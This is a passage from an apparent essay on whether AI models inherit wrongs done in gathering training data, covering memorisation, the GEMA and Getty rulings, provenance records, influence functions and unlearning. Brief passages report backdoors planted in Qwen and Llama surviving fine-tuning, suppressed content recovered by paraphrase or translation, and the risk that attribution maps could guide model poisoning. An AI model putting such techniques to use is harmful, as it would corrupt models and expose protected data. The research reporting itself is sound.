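An archive that restricts a recording can still release, return or destroy it later. The Pitt Rivers Museum removed all human remains from display in 2020. Because it had kept some Tibetan remains, it was later able to put them back on display, after working with the community and getting its agreement.

A company that receives the council's complaint should therefore quarantine the recordings before it decides what to do with them. The council also has to trust whoever controls access to them. Under the Protocols, a community can ask an institution to hold its records in trust until the community is ready to take them. The company could similarly move its copy to an archive the council chooses. It should also agree on a date for a final decision, so that it doesn't keep the recordings indefinitely by calling them restricted.

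Whatever happens to the recordings, the company should keep a record of what it held, where it got it, who objected and why, and which models it had already trained. If it deletes the paperwork along with the recordings, the council may never learn that Larch was trained on its elders' stories, and will find it hard to ask for payment or changes to the model. The record doesn't need to contain the recordings, so the company can keep it after deleting them. But it should be careful about what it makes public, because a list of the patients whose letters it had deleted would reveal who had been a patient.

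An institution that returns an original may still keep a copy. Champney considers a museum that scans Native American skulls before returning them. Some people in the field think the scans deserve as much respect as the bones, and others think they matter no more than a drawing of a living person. If the company returned the recordings but kept running Larch, the council could raise a similar objection. However, a scan reproduces the shape of one skull, while a model may retain anything from whole sentences of a recording to almost nothing recognisable.

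## Whether a model inherits the wrongs done in gathering its data

A company that has returned the fishing community's recordings but still sells access to Larch can say that it no longer has the stories, only a list of numbers. Whether that answers the council depends on what a model must take from its data to inherit the wrongs done in gathering it.

### Three accounts of inheritance

Under the retention account, a model inherits a wrong only if someone can still extract the material from it. Under the causal account, which is much broader, the wrong persists wherever the material shaped the weights, even if nobody can recover any of it. Under the benefit account, the wrong persists as long as somebody benefits from an ability the model gained from the material.

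All three accounts condemn a model that recites a patient's letter to paying customers, but they disagree about other cases.

| Case | Retention | Causal | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch recites part of a letter to a paying customer | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| Larch can't reproduce any letter, but summarises drug histories better because of them | Ended | Persists | Persists while the company earns money from the summaries |
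| Larch can recite a letter, but the company gives the model away and nobody profits | Persists | Persists | Ended |
| The company retrains Larch from random weights without the letters or anything derived from them | Ended | Ended | Ended, apart from money already earned |

### How a model memorises text

A model memorises a passage when training makes each of its words very likely to follow the words before it. If the model gives each correct next word a probability of 0.99, anyone who types the passage's opening has a chance of $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, of getting the next 50 words. If that probability is 0.5, which is still high for ordinary prose, the chance is $0.5^{50}$, less than one in a quadrillion.

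Repetition in the training data is a common cause of memorization. A German judgment against OpenAI, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), gives the example of text that is repeated because it appears on many public websites. This is awkward for the retention account, which will tend to protect a famous songwriter better than an obscure one whose work the company took in the same way.

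It is also unclear how hard someone must try, and fail, to recover the material before it counts as unrecoverable. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the misuse of the term "machine unlearning", cites studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten content by paraphrasing a question, asking it in another language or fine-tuning the model a little more. If the company only trains Larch to refuse questions about the letters, it has suppressed them, and they may still be recoverable. Even an honest test can show only that today's extraction methods failed.

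It also has to be clear whether the retention account covers only wording or information as well. Larch might never repeat a sentence from the recordings and still tell a stranger where the best fishing ground is. Copyright generally protects an author's expression, so it would be little help to the council. The council cares about the location, so an account that covered only wording would not address its complaint.

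### The rulings in Munich and London

GEMA, a German collecting society that manages rights for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were. The Munich Regional Court compared the answers with the originals and found that two models, 4 and 4o, had memorised the lyrics. In November 2025 it held that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law. It was enough that the lyrics had gone into the parameters and that a user could get them out, and GEMA didn't have to point to a distinct record inside the model.

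Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court accepted that the exception for text and data mining covers the copies a developer makes while compiling a dataset. It refused to extend the exception to copies that training leaves in the model. The court also rejected the argument that songwriters had implicitly consented, because training was not a common use that they should have expected.

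The finding of infringement fits the retention account, but the remedy also concerns benefit. The court ordered OpenAI to disclose its revenue from the infringements and to pay damages, which German law allows a rightholder to base on the infringer's profit.

In the same month, the High Court ruled against the picture agency Getty Images in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty had accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, reports that Getty struggled to prove that the training took place in the UK and dropped that claim before the trial ended. The remaining copyright question was whether the finished model, which people in the UK could download, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

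Getty's argument was close to the causal account. Getty said the model was an infringing copy from the moment it existed, because developing it involved copying the pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. She relied on an earlier case about a memory chip, which had been an infringing copy only for the short time it held copied material. Both sides accepted that the weights of Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures, and she found that they never had. The copying during development was therefore "of no relevance" to this question. Getty warned that firms could copy works abroad and import the resulting models, but the judge did not think Parliament could have meant the rule to cover something that isn't a copy.

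The two judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Both judges asked whether the model contained the works, but the evidence differed. In Munich, the lawyers had typed in a question and got a song back, while in London the parties agreed that the model stored no pictures. The English ruling rejects the causal account, but only as a reading of one statute. It does not decide whether the training would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in the UK.

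Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and its appeal was still open in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). In London, the High Court trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered the point before (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

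GEMA won a second case in Munich on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* says the court found that versions of the model on German servers had memorised the songs, because short, open-ended prompts could reconstruct much of them. LG München I (2026) also forbade Suno to copy the works in the United States for training, and that part of the order doesn't depend on what the model retains. The judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reported it. The EU's highest court may eventually decide what counts as a copy in a model. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, but that concerns the chatbot's output rather than the contents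 of its weights.

### When a model counts as anonymous

For personal data, the main European guidance is Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract data about the people in the training set, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must cover every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

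If a company trained a model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach doesn't make that operation unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, the effect of the breach depends on the case. A second company that deploys such a model should make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully.

This is the retention account with a stricter test than the one in Munich. The test counts information as well as wording, and it isn't limited to simple questions. For Larch, removing the names, as the clinic did, would not be enough, because a letter about a rare disease in a small town can still identify the patient.

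The Board's approach would let a company train a model on letters it had no right to use, make the model anonymous, and keep using it. The opinion partly guards against this, because regulators can still fine the developer for the unlawful training and, where proportionate, order it to erase the dataset or even the model. The opinion is guidance for regulators, so EU courts may disagree.

### A skill that outlasts the text

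Yoon and colleagues describe a case that the retention account handles badly. A developer trains a model on worked examples of mathematical reasoning without authority to use them, and later has to remove them. The developer changes the model so that it no longer answers the questions in those examples. Anyone who tests only those questions will conclude that the examples have been removed. But the model may still solve many other hard problems because it learned from the examples how to reason through them. Such a skill is a derived capability, which a model gains partly from particular data and keeps after it can no longer reproduce that data.

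Their test compares the model with one retrained without the examples. Suppose the original solves 70% of a set of new problems and the retrained model solves 55%. The examples then account for 15 percentage points of skill, which remain if the developer only blocks the text. If the retrained model also solves 70%, the model would have learned the skill from its other data anyway, and the developer may keep the skill.

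This comparison answers the most obvious objection to the causal account. Every forum post slightly changes the weights, so if any effect were enough, one wrongly taken post would taint all of Larch. Measuring how much the material changed what the model can do gives a more sensible result, although retraining a large model to find out is expensive.

American regulators have used a less precise version of the causal account. In *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint*, Belkadi and Jasserand (2023) examine four settlements in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies delete models built with wrongly obtained data. They find no sign that the orders rested on traces of personal data in the models, and compare the reasoning to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule, under which American courts exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search. They want regulators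 to establish what a model contains before ordering anyone to delete or retrain it. That would make the orders more precise, but a regulator who looked only for traces of personal data would miss the mathematical skill.

A defender of the company might say that someone who learned long division from a stolen textbook doesn't have to forget it. That seems right, and it counts against switching off a model merely because its training data was wrongly gathered. The pupil still owes the shop for the book, though. The analogy is also limited, because a pupil can't make a million copies of herself and rent them out, whereas companies train models in order to sell the same skill many times over.

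The benefit account is attractive because it focuses on what the company gains, which suits the writers whose books Larch was trained on, since their main complaint is about money. It also overlaps with Butt's argument that innocent people may owe something for what they gain from an injustice. But it fits the patients badly. If Larch ran at a loss and had no profitable users, a patient whose letter it recited would be just as exposed. The company can't resolve her complaint by showing that it made no profit, or by paying her while the model continues to recite the letter. The benefit account is therefore better for measuring what a company owes than for judging whether a wrong continues.

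### One post among forty million

The causal and benefit accounts both run into trouble when the material comes from a very large number of people. Larch's forum supplied 40 million posts. Suppose that without any of them, Larch would answer 60% of home-repair questions correctly, and with all of them it answers 80%. The first posts teach it a great deal and later ones mostly repeat what it has already seen. An invented curve with this shape gives the percentage of correct answers from $n$ posts as

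$$A(n) = 60 + 20\,\frac{\ln(1 + n/40{,}000)}{\ln(1{,}001)}$$

| Posts removed before retraining | Posts left | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 million | 80.0% |
| One | 39,999,999 | 80.0% |
| Half | 20 million | 78.0% |
| 90% | 4 million | 73.4% |
| 99% | 400,000 | 66.9% |
| All | 0 | 60.0% |

Removing a single post lowers the score by about 0.00000007 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 questions, chance alone would move the score by about 0.4 points, more than five million times as much, so no contributor could show that her post made a difference.

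The individual effects also don't add up to the effect of the whole forum. Forty million losses of that size come to about 2.9 points, but the forum as a whole contributes 20. The gap arises because each calculation keeps everyone else's posts in the data, and somebody else has usually explained the same leaking tap. If every contributor had to prove her own share in this way, the company could keep about 17 of the 20 points without owing anyone for them.

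This is a good reason to let the claim belong to the group. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village of a hundred people, each with a plate of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry. Glover argued that tiny effects can add up to a serious harm, even if each bandit made no noticeable difference to anyone. In Larch's case there is only one taker. The company wanted the whole forum and would hardly have bothered to collect one post, so it seems fair to assess what it owes for the forum as a whole.

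One objection is that some of the forum's users may not mind, and a group claim could be made on their behalf against their wishes. A more awkward one is that the users have no body like the fishing community's council to receive a payment, only the forum's owner, whom they may distrust. Equal shares would avoid the need for a representative, but if the forum's contribution earned the company €8 million a year, each post would bring its writer 20 cents. A fund that supports the forum, run by people its users elect, seems more practical. Justifying it requires only the claim that the company should pay for the collection, not a theory of the forum as a moral person.

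The courts have not settled this either. Stability admitted for the purposes of the Getty case that about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites were in LAION-2B-en, a collection of some two billion captioned images. The judge declined to determine how many of Getty's copyright works Stability had used in training, partly because checking the rights to each would be "plainly impractical". Yet some of the images that Stable Diffusion generated bore versions of Getty's watermark, and she found trade mark infringement in a limited number of cases. Both sides agreed that the model had stored none of the photographs, but it had learned a mark that many of them shared. This is at least a plausible sign that a model can retain something from a collection that it does not retain from any single item. However, Getty produced no evidence linking the number of watermarked training images to the number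 of watermarks in the output.

German collecting societies have a legal advantage in bringing such claims. According to Bristows, the Munich court accepted jurisdiction over Suno's training in America under a rule that collecting societies can use but publishers and record labels can't. Even so, GEMA's two cases concerned nine lyrics and six musical works, and the court found memorisation in both. They show that an organisation can sue for many people, but not whether it could claim for influence spread so thinly that no single song stands out.

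Dilution affects only claims about what the material contributed. A patient who complains that nobody asked her for permission has the same complaint whether the company took 10 letters or 200,000.

### How a wrong could pass into other models

Other models may also be derived from Larch. In fine-tuning, another firm starts from Larch's weights, so its model may still reproduce whatever Larch had memorised. In distillation, the firm trains a new model to imitate Larch's answers, and the letters reach the new model only if Larch repeated them in those answers. Synthetic data works similarly, except that the firm uses Larch to write a dataset, which other developers may then mix with their own. A model made through distillation or synthetic data can acquire Larch's skill at reading drug histories without receiving any sentence from a patient.

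Chains of dependency between models and datasets are common. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced by hand the ancestry of 15 families of models, some open and some closed. It recorded 1,161 artifacts (models, datasets, benchmarks, websites and AI services) and 2,778 dependencies between them. Some artifacts were nine steps away from the finished model. In one such chain, OLMo 3 learned partly from the output of its predecessor, OLMo 2, so removing a document from OLMo 3's own training data would not remove what OLMo 2 had learned from it and passed on.

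The map for OLMo 3 alone has 681 artifacts and 1,357 dependencies. OLMo 3's developers document their work unusually fully, so the other maps are probably smaller partly because less information is public about those models. The researchers generally stopped tracing when they reached a website, an AI service or another foundation model, so the real chains may be longer.

Hong and colleagues distinguish 13 kinds of dependency, some much more remote than distillation. For example, a developer might use Larch only to score web pages, then train another model on the best ones. The training data would contain no text generated by Larch, but Larch would have influenced which pages were included. On an unrestricted causal account, the new model would inherit the wrong done to the patients, which is hard to believe.

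Still, specific content can pass from one model to the next. Hong and colleagues report that Anthropic inadvertently trained the initial version of Claude 4 on false statements generated by Claude 3, and that the new model repeated them. They also cite researchers who planted backdoors in Qwen and Llama models and found that the backdoors survived fine-tuning. These are technical faults rather than moral wrongs, but a later model could inherit a memorised letter in the same ways.

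Datasets can also be built from other datasets. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to trace the sources of 83 influential datasets for the later stages of training, and found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. One of these, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark that its makers had never explicitly included, because the problems had come in through other datasets. In another, open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the entries were redundant because its makers had included the same source by more than one route. A developer who removed the fishing community's stories from one source could easily miss copies that came in through another.

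### Where inheritance ends

The number of steps is a poor guide to how much a descendant inherits. If each step preserves 90% of a skill, 39% of it remains after nine steps, but if each preserves 10%, only a billionth does. Distillation often aims to keep a particular skill, so it may preserve most of it, while training on a general dataset with a few of Larch's answers may preserve almost nothing.

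For private information, a model's distance from Larch doesn't matter. If a model nine steps from Larch reproduces a patient's letter, it exposes her as much as Larch did. Her complaint about exposure ends only when nobody can recover the information. The retention account is right here, if it uses something like the EDPB's strict test.

A claim on a capability ends sooner. American courts limit the poisonous tree rule by admitting evidence if the police also had an independent source for it, would inevitably have found it lawfully, or found it after the link to the illegal search had become too weak. The retraining test applies much the same idea to models. Advice about leaking taps is in hundreds of repair manuals, so a descendant of Larch would probably have learned it without the forum. This defence is much weaker for a skill that a model could hardly have learned from other data.

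Payment can also end a claim if the claimant wanted money. Once an author has sold the company a licence that covers Larch and its descendants, she has no reason to charge the maker of each descendant too. A licence for Larch alone would leave the descendants open to a further claim.

The firm with the repair app isn't to blame for what went into Larch, but its app can inherit the wrong even though the firm didn't know about it. If the app reveals a fishing ground that only the elders' recordings describe, the council can still ask the firm to stop.

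## Recording where data came from and estimating what it did

The fishing community's council can't ask the repair firm to stop until somebody establishes that the elders' recordings went into Larch. The council may also want the speakers named, and the firm may want to know whether its app would have revealed the fishing ground without the recordings. AI researchers call all three tasks "attribution," but each needs different evidence.

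### Source, credit and influence

One of Larch's 60,000 books might be a plumbing manual. Its provenance record would show that the company bought a second-hand copy in 2023, scanned it and paid the author nothing. Crediting the author would mean naming or paying her. An influence estimate would be a calculation of how much the manual changed Larch's answers about taps.

Having one of these doesn't provide the others. A complete provenance record doesn't show whether the manual made any difference, since Larch may have learned the same advice from the forum. The company could credit the author in a list of 60,000 names without revealing how it got her manual. An influence estimate might rank the manual first for every question about taps without showing whether she had agreed to its use. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that developers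 should use influence estimates to help choose training data, but accept that a contribution "never confers permission to train on contested data".

An influence score can't be used to determine whether an author deserves payment, or how much, because that is a question about fairness. Her work, like a single forum post, may score close to zero just because others gave the same advice.

### How a provenance record works

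*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's weights do not link back to its training data by default. Developers therefore have to record the data's provenance while they collect and process it. W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, publishes a general scheme for this called PROV. *PROV-DM* describes provenance in terms of entities (things, such as a file), activities (things that happened, such as a scan) and agents (people, organisations or programs with some responsibility for what happened). The record shows which entities an activity used and generated, which agent carried it out and on whose behalf, and when.

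In the example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger called Betty spots an apparent mistake in a newspaper's crime chart. The chart's provenance record shows that Derek, working for a firm called Chart Generators Inc., combined a government dataset with a list of regions and drew the chart from the result. Betty can therefore check each step and knows whom to ask.

A record for the clinic's letters could have four steps:

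1. The clinic's records office exports 200,000 letters to a file.
2. A program uses that file and generates a second one without the names.
3. An engineer, acting for the company, mixes the second file into the training dataset.
4. A training run uses the dataset and generates Larch.

An auditor can follow the links backwards from Larch to the clinic. If a patient withdraws, the company can follow the links forwards from her letter to every file and model made with it. The company might also log the order of the training batches, which can help if it later has to remove data.

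Each entity needs a stable identifier that still works after someone moves or renames the file. It also needs a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so if the clinic's copy and the company's copy have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. For the same reason, comparing hashes won't identify a cropped or reformatted copy. Separate fields hold the licence and the terms of consent, preferably in standard codes that software can filter.

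*SetGo* (Wilkinson, Shpilker and Brewer, 2026) presents a toolkit that checks for many of these fields. The paper tests it on the records of four scientific datasets, covering climate, proteins, materials and nuclear fusion. The records lacked persistent identifiers, machine-readable licences or provenance information, and scored between 52% and 57% against the FAIR principles. Adding the missing entries raised the scores to between 81% and 91%. Software can check the format of a consent entry but not whether the clinic's patients understood what they signed.

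### Recording facts as well as verdicts

Suppose in 2024 the company's lawyer reads the clinic's form and enters "permitted" beside all 200,000 letters. By 2030 the ethics committees have changed their view of what counts as consent. The lawyer applied the 2024 standard, so the entry is little help in applying the new one. If the company has nothing else on file, it can only keep or drop the whole batch.

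Suppose the record also shows that from 2021 the clinic gave patients a leaflet explaining that companies might use their letters to build software, and that 70,000 of the letters came from those patients. The company can quarantine the other 130,000 and ask the committees whether the leaflet was enough. Other recorded facts would help with other changes in moral judgment.

| What the record contains | What someone can do with it in 2030 |
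|---|---|
| "Permitted" | Accept or reject the whole batch |
| Each version of the form, with its dates | Separate the letters by what patients signed |
| What leaflets and staff told patients | Find patients who got a fuller explanation or a narrower promise |
| How the company got the letters, and what it paid | Apply a new norm against selling medical records |
| A code that only the clinic can match to a patient | Let the clinic ask her |
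| Who decided that the use was permitted, when, and under which rule | Review the decision when that rule changes |

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes a questionnaire to accompany every dataset and acknowledges that creators can't anticipate every possible use. They also can't foresee every norm. But the disputes over biobanks and archives depended on much the same facts: who collected the material, when, how, and what they told people.

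The lawyer's verdict is still worth recording, but it shouldn't be the only entry. Software that filters millions of documents needs a yes or a no, and the verdict is also evidence of what people believed in 2024, which matters when someone asks who was to blame.

The record also needs a place to note later changes to a document's status, such as a retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, October 2026) estimated that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training, contained about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, although a public database lists them. Gracia proposes giving each document a field that points to any correction or retraction. For Larch, a similar field could point to the clinic's current list of withdrawals.

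The evidence that such labels would help a model is only partial. When Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With dates and labels added, they picked it 93% of the time. But the labels were in the question, so the test doesn't show what effect labels would have in training data. An AI model also did nearly all the reading and judging for the study, with little human review.

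### How licences and notices get lost

Records often disappear as people reuse data. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced datasets and models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, to applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. They could trace only a small part of this reuse, because just 7.1% of the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face named a training dataset.

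The February 2026 audit examined three common licences that let people reuse material freely if they pass on the licence text and the copyright notice, which names the owner. Of 1,015 datasets labelled with one of these licences, only 23 included both. Developers preserved the notice in only 16 of the 58 cases where a model used a dataset that had both. Of 2,227 applications built on at least one properly documented dataset or model, only 142 preserved any of the notices.

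The sample of 58 links is small. The audit also looked for the notice's own wording, so a developer who thanked the dataset's creators in different words counted as a failure. Still, copying a notice takes only a minute, and about 94% of the applications included none of the notices they should have passed on. The sites' habits probably explain much of this. Hugging Face users usually pick a licence label for the page, whereas GitHub users conventionally include a licence file, and 74% of the permissively licensed applications had complete paperwork of their own. A label without the file records a conclusion without the evidence for it. Even a preserved notice doesn't prove permission, because someone can upload another person's book and put a free licence on it.

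### What CommonPool left out

Developers can also lose facts when they collect data. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image links and captions from the DataComp project. They searched a sample of 47.7 million English-language items for copyright claims in the captions, the images and the image files' metadata. About 2.6% had one, which suggests about 122 million in the whole dataset. The three searches mostly found different items, and searching only the captions would have found less than a tenth of the claims.

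The researchers also checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106. The automatic detectors they tried did poorly on the same images. Among images from the 50 largest web domains, 60% came from sites whose terms forbid scraping.

The audit shows that CommonPool contains plenty of evidence about owners' wishes that nobody acted on. Its figures don't measure how many people refused AI training, because a copyright notice asserts ownership against every kind of copying and most of the bans on scraping don't mention AI. An image with no notice may also be under copyright.

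CommonPool stores the address of each image file but not of the web page where the image appeared, which is a bigger problem for anyone judging the dataset by later norms. Nearly half the images from the top 50 domains sit on delivery networks or hosting services. An auditor can't learn what a photographer wanted from the terms of the Amazon storage service that her website uses. Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include the page address. If the datasets also included a dated copy of the site's terms, a later auditor could see what the owner had asked for at the time.

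### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

MS-Celeb-1M was a large Microsoft collection of face photographs. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) reports that Microsoft removed it from its website in June 2019 and told the *Financial Times* that "the research challenge is over". A group at Imperial College London still offered a cleaned version, which it had supplied for a face recognition competition that year. The 2020 study used this version to test how including a person in the training data affects whether a system can identify them.

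Another dataset, DukeMTMC, came from eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus in 2014. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), researchers had distributed the footage without the consent of the people in it, and the dataset was taken down on 2 June 2019 after press coverage. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that a 2021 study by Peng and colleagues found both datasets still widely available on file-sharing sites and in derived versions. The study also found that researchers had used withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in papers published months after the retractions. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* says that some people had drawn masks on the faces to train recognition systems for the pandemic, and that derived datasets can lose the original's warnings.

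Later work suggests that little has improved. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites a count of 21 GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found no standard process for withdrawing a dataset. It cites a case study of six prominent withdrawals in which three datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had disappeared without any stated reason. A researcher who finds a copy of such a dataset on another site cannot tell from the copy that anything is wrong.

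It would be better to remove the files and leave the page. The research site Papers with Code did something similar for Tiny Images, another withdrawn collection, with a warning not to use it. The page could also list hashes of the withdrawn files so that other sites can detect exact copies, though not cropped or masked copies.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that closing a dataset after outsiders have audited it is often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems. It also urges large institutions to open their hidden datasets to audits. If only public datasets are audited, companies can avoid scrutiny by keeping theirs private. Larch's company never published its dataset, so outsiders could not have discovered the patients' letters in it or demanded their withdrawal.

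### The leave-one-out question

Provenance can show that the plumbing manual went into Larch. To find out what it did there, one would ask how Larch would have differed without it. Retraining would answer that, but only at the cost of another training run for every document. An influence function estimates the answer from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trace the idea to statistics in the 1970s and its use in deep learning to Koh and Liang in 2017. The formula is

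$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(w, q)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(w, z)$$

Here $z$ is the training document, $q$ is the query (the text whose prediction we want to explain), $w$ is the finished weights and $L$ is the loss, as before. $\nabla L(w, z)$ and $\nabla L(w, q)$ are the gradients, or lists of slopes, for the document and the query. $H$, the Hessian, is a table with a row and a column for every weight. It describes how the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights move, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. The symbol $\top$ means that the first list is multiplied by the other entry by entry and the results are added up.

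Multiplying $H^{-1}$ by the document's gradient gives the direction in which the weights would shift if the document counted slightly less in training. The query's gradient converts that shift into a change in the query's loss. With $n$ training documents, removing $z$ should raise that loss by about $I(z,q)/n$, so a positive score means that the document helped.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, which is the number of hours it predicts for every repair job, and its loss is half the squared error. If 100 past jobs averaged 5 hours, training sets $w = 5$. One of those jobs took 9 hours, and the query is a job that took 6. The gradients are $5 - 9 = -4$ and $5 - 6 = -1$, and $H = 1$, so the score is 4 and the predicted change in the query's loss is $4/100 = 0.04$. Retraining without the 9-hour job moves the weight to $491/99$, or about 4.96, and raises the loss on the query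 by 0.0412, which is very close to the estimate.

The formula suits language models much less well. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, where any small change to the weights increases the average loss. Developers rarely train for that long, and the loss may be flat or fall in some directions. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates, moving it away from the leave-one-out effect. Even for GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million weights, $H$ would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers use compressed approximations. Retraining also involves chance, so two runs with different random seeds can give different estimates of a single document's effect.

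### Tests against real retraining

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested their own compressed method by retraining GPT-2 small on 1,024 Wikipedia passages. They picked 50 of the passages at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 more that each left out a different one of the chosen passages, for 2,550 runs in total. They averaged over the seeds and compared the estimated and measured effects on 487 test passages.

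For each test passage, LoRIF ranked the 50 removals by estimated effect. The average correlation between these rankings and the rankings by measured effect was 0.397, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. An earlier method, LoGRA, reached 0.365. LoRIF's scores are therefore informative, but too inaccurate for dividing a royalty among individual authors. A company that used them would often overpay one author and underpay another. It would also normally have only one training run, without 50 seeds to average.

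The scores were more useful for groups of passages. In a second test with 232,585 passages, the researchers removed the quarter that LoRIF had scored as most helpful for a query. The model's perplexity on that query, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose by 13.1 on average. When they removed the lowest-scored quarter instead, perplexity fell by 4.2. Both changes were in the expected direction, though the test covered only ten queries.

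Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions in a different way in November 2026. From a training corpus, they removed every sentence they could find that had a certain property, such as containing a grammatical construction or a particular fact. They trained one model with those sentences and another without them, and kept the queries that only the first model got right. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly for those queries.

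For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right property. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, and an ordinary keyword search did far better. For facts, the best figure was 35%. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

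A sentence that only mentions Paris may have helped the model, so these aren't all errors. But a company that paid writers according to their text's influence could reward whoever mentioned Paris and give nothing to the person who wrote down the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation and unwarranted blame. They trained each model with a single seed, and the models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

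High influence scores are also an unreliable guide to what to delete. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues in which dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. Scoring individual words in context worked much better, because a few words in otherwise harmless documents accounted for much of the effect.

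### Searching the training text

Another approach is to search the training data without using the model's weights. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models and finds passages in it that appear word for word in the model's published training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of exact search takes about 4.5 seconds per query on average.

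A match is much easier to check than an influence score, because anyone can compare the two passages. But it shows only that the text was in the training data. If Larch repeats a sentence about washers that appears on 300 websites, the search finds all 300 but doesn't show which of them influenced the model, or whether Larch would have written the sentence anyway. The search can also miss real influence, such as when Larch reveals the location of the fishing ground in entirely new words.

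Gurioli and colleagues built a code search that can find matches despite some changes, such as renamed variables. It first picks out 100 similar pieces of code and then compares them in detail. They caution that a similar source doesn't prove that the model memorised it or that anyone plagiarised it. A match can still help with giving credit, because the source's record may name its author and licence.

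Both tools need access to the training data. The council could not search Larch's dataset unless the company opened it or ran the search for the council.

### When the record is itself sensitive

A detailed record can harm the people it is meant to protect. Even W3C's simple example includes Derek's name and e-mail address, although Betty could have written to his firm instead. An entry linking a letter to a patient reveals that she attended the clinic, and a public search tool might display the letter itself. LoRIF stores a compressed gradient for every training document. Gradients can reveal something about the text they were computed from, so the company should protect that index as carefully as the letters.

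Records can also help people with bad intentions. Matlin and colleagues warn that a map of which data produces which abilities could guide someone who wants to poison a model, and Sindlinger and colleagues mention removal requests designed to damage one. European data protection law also requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need for their purpose, and the chance that data might be useful under some future norm is a weak purpose on its own.

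These are good reasons to divide the record. The company can publish the facts that apply to a whole batch, such as the wording of the form, the dates and the number of letters. As with coded biobank samples, each letter gets a random code and only the clinic keeps the key. A hash of the patient number would be less safe, because an outsider could hash every possible number until one matched. If a patient asks whether Larch was trained on her letter, the clinic can check her identity and tell her. The clinic should name another institution to take over the key if it closes.

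For some people, even a restricted list is too dangerous. The woman whose real name appeared on the cover of *On Our Backs* might prefer that nobody keep a file connecting her to the pictures. A company holding such material could record only the number of items and the terms on which it got them, but then it could never ask her for permission.

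## Removing data from a trained model

Suppose the ethics committees rule in 2030 that the leaflet was enough for the patients who received it, and that the company may not use the other 130,000 letters. Deleting those letters from the dataset takes minutes but doesn't change Larch's weights. Researchers call attempts to change the weights as well "machine unlearning", but the term now covers several different procedures, and only some of them remove anything.

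### A definition based on retraining

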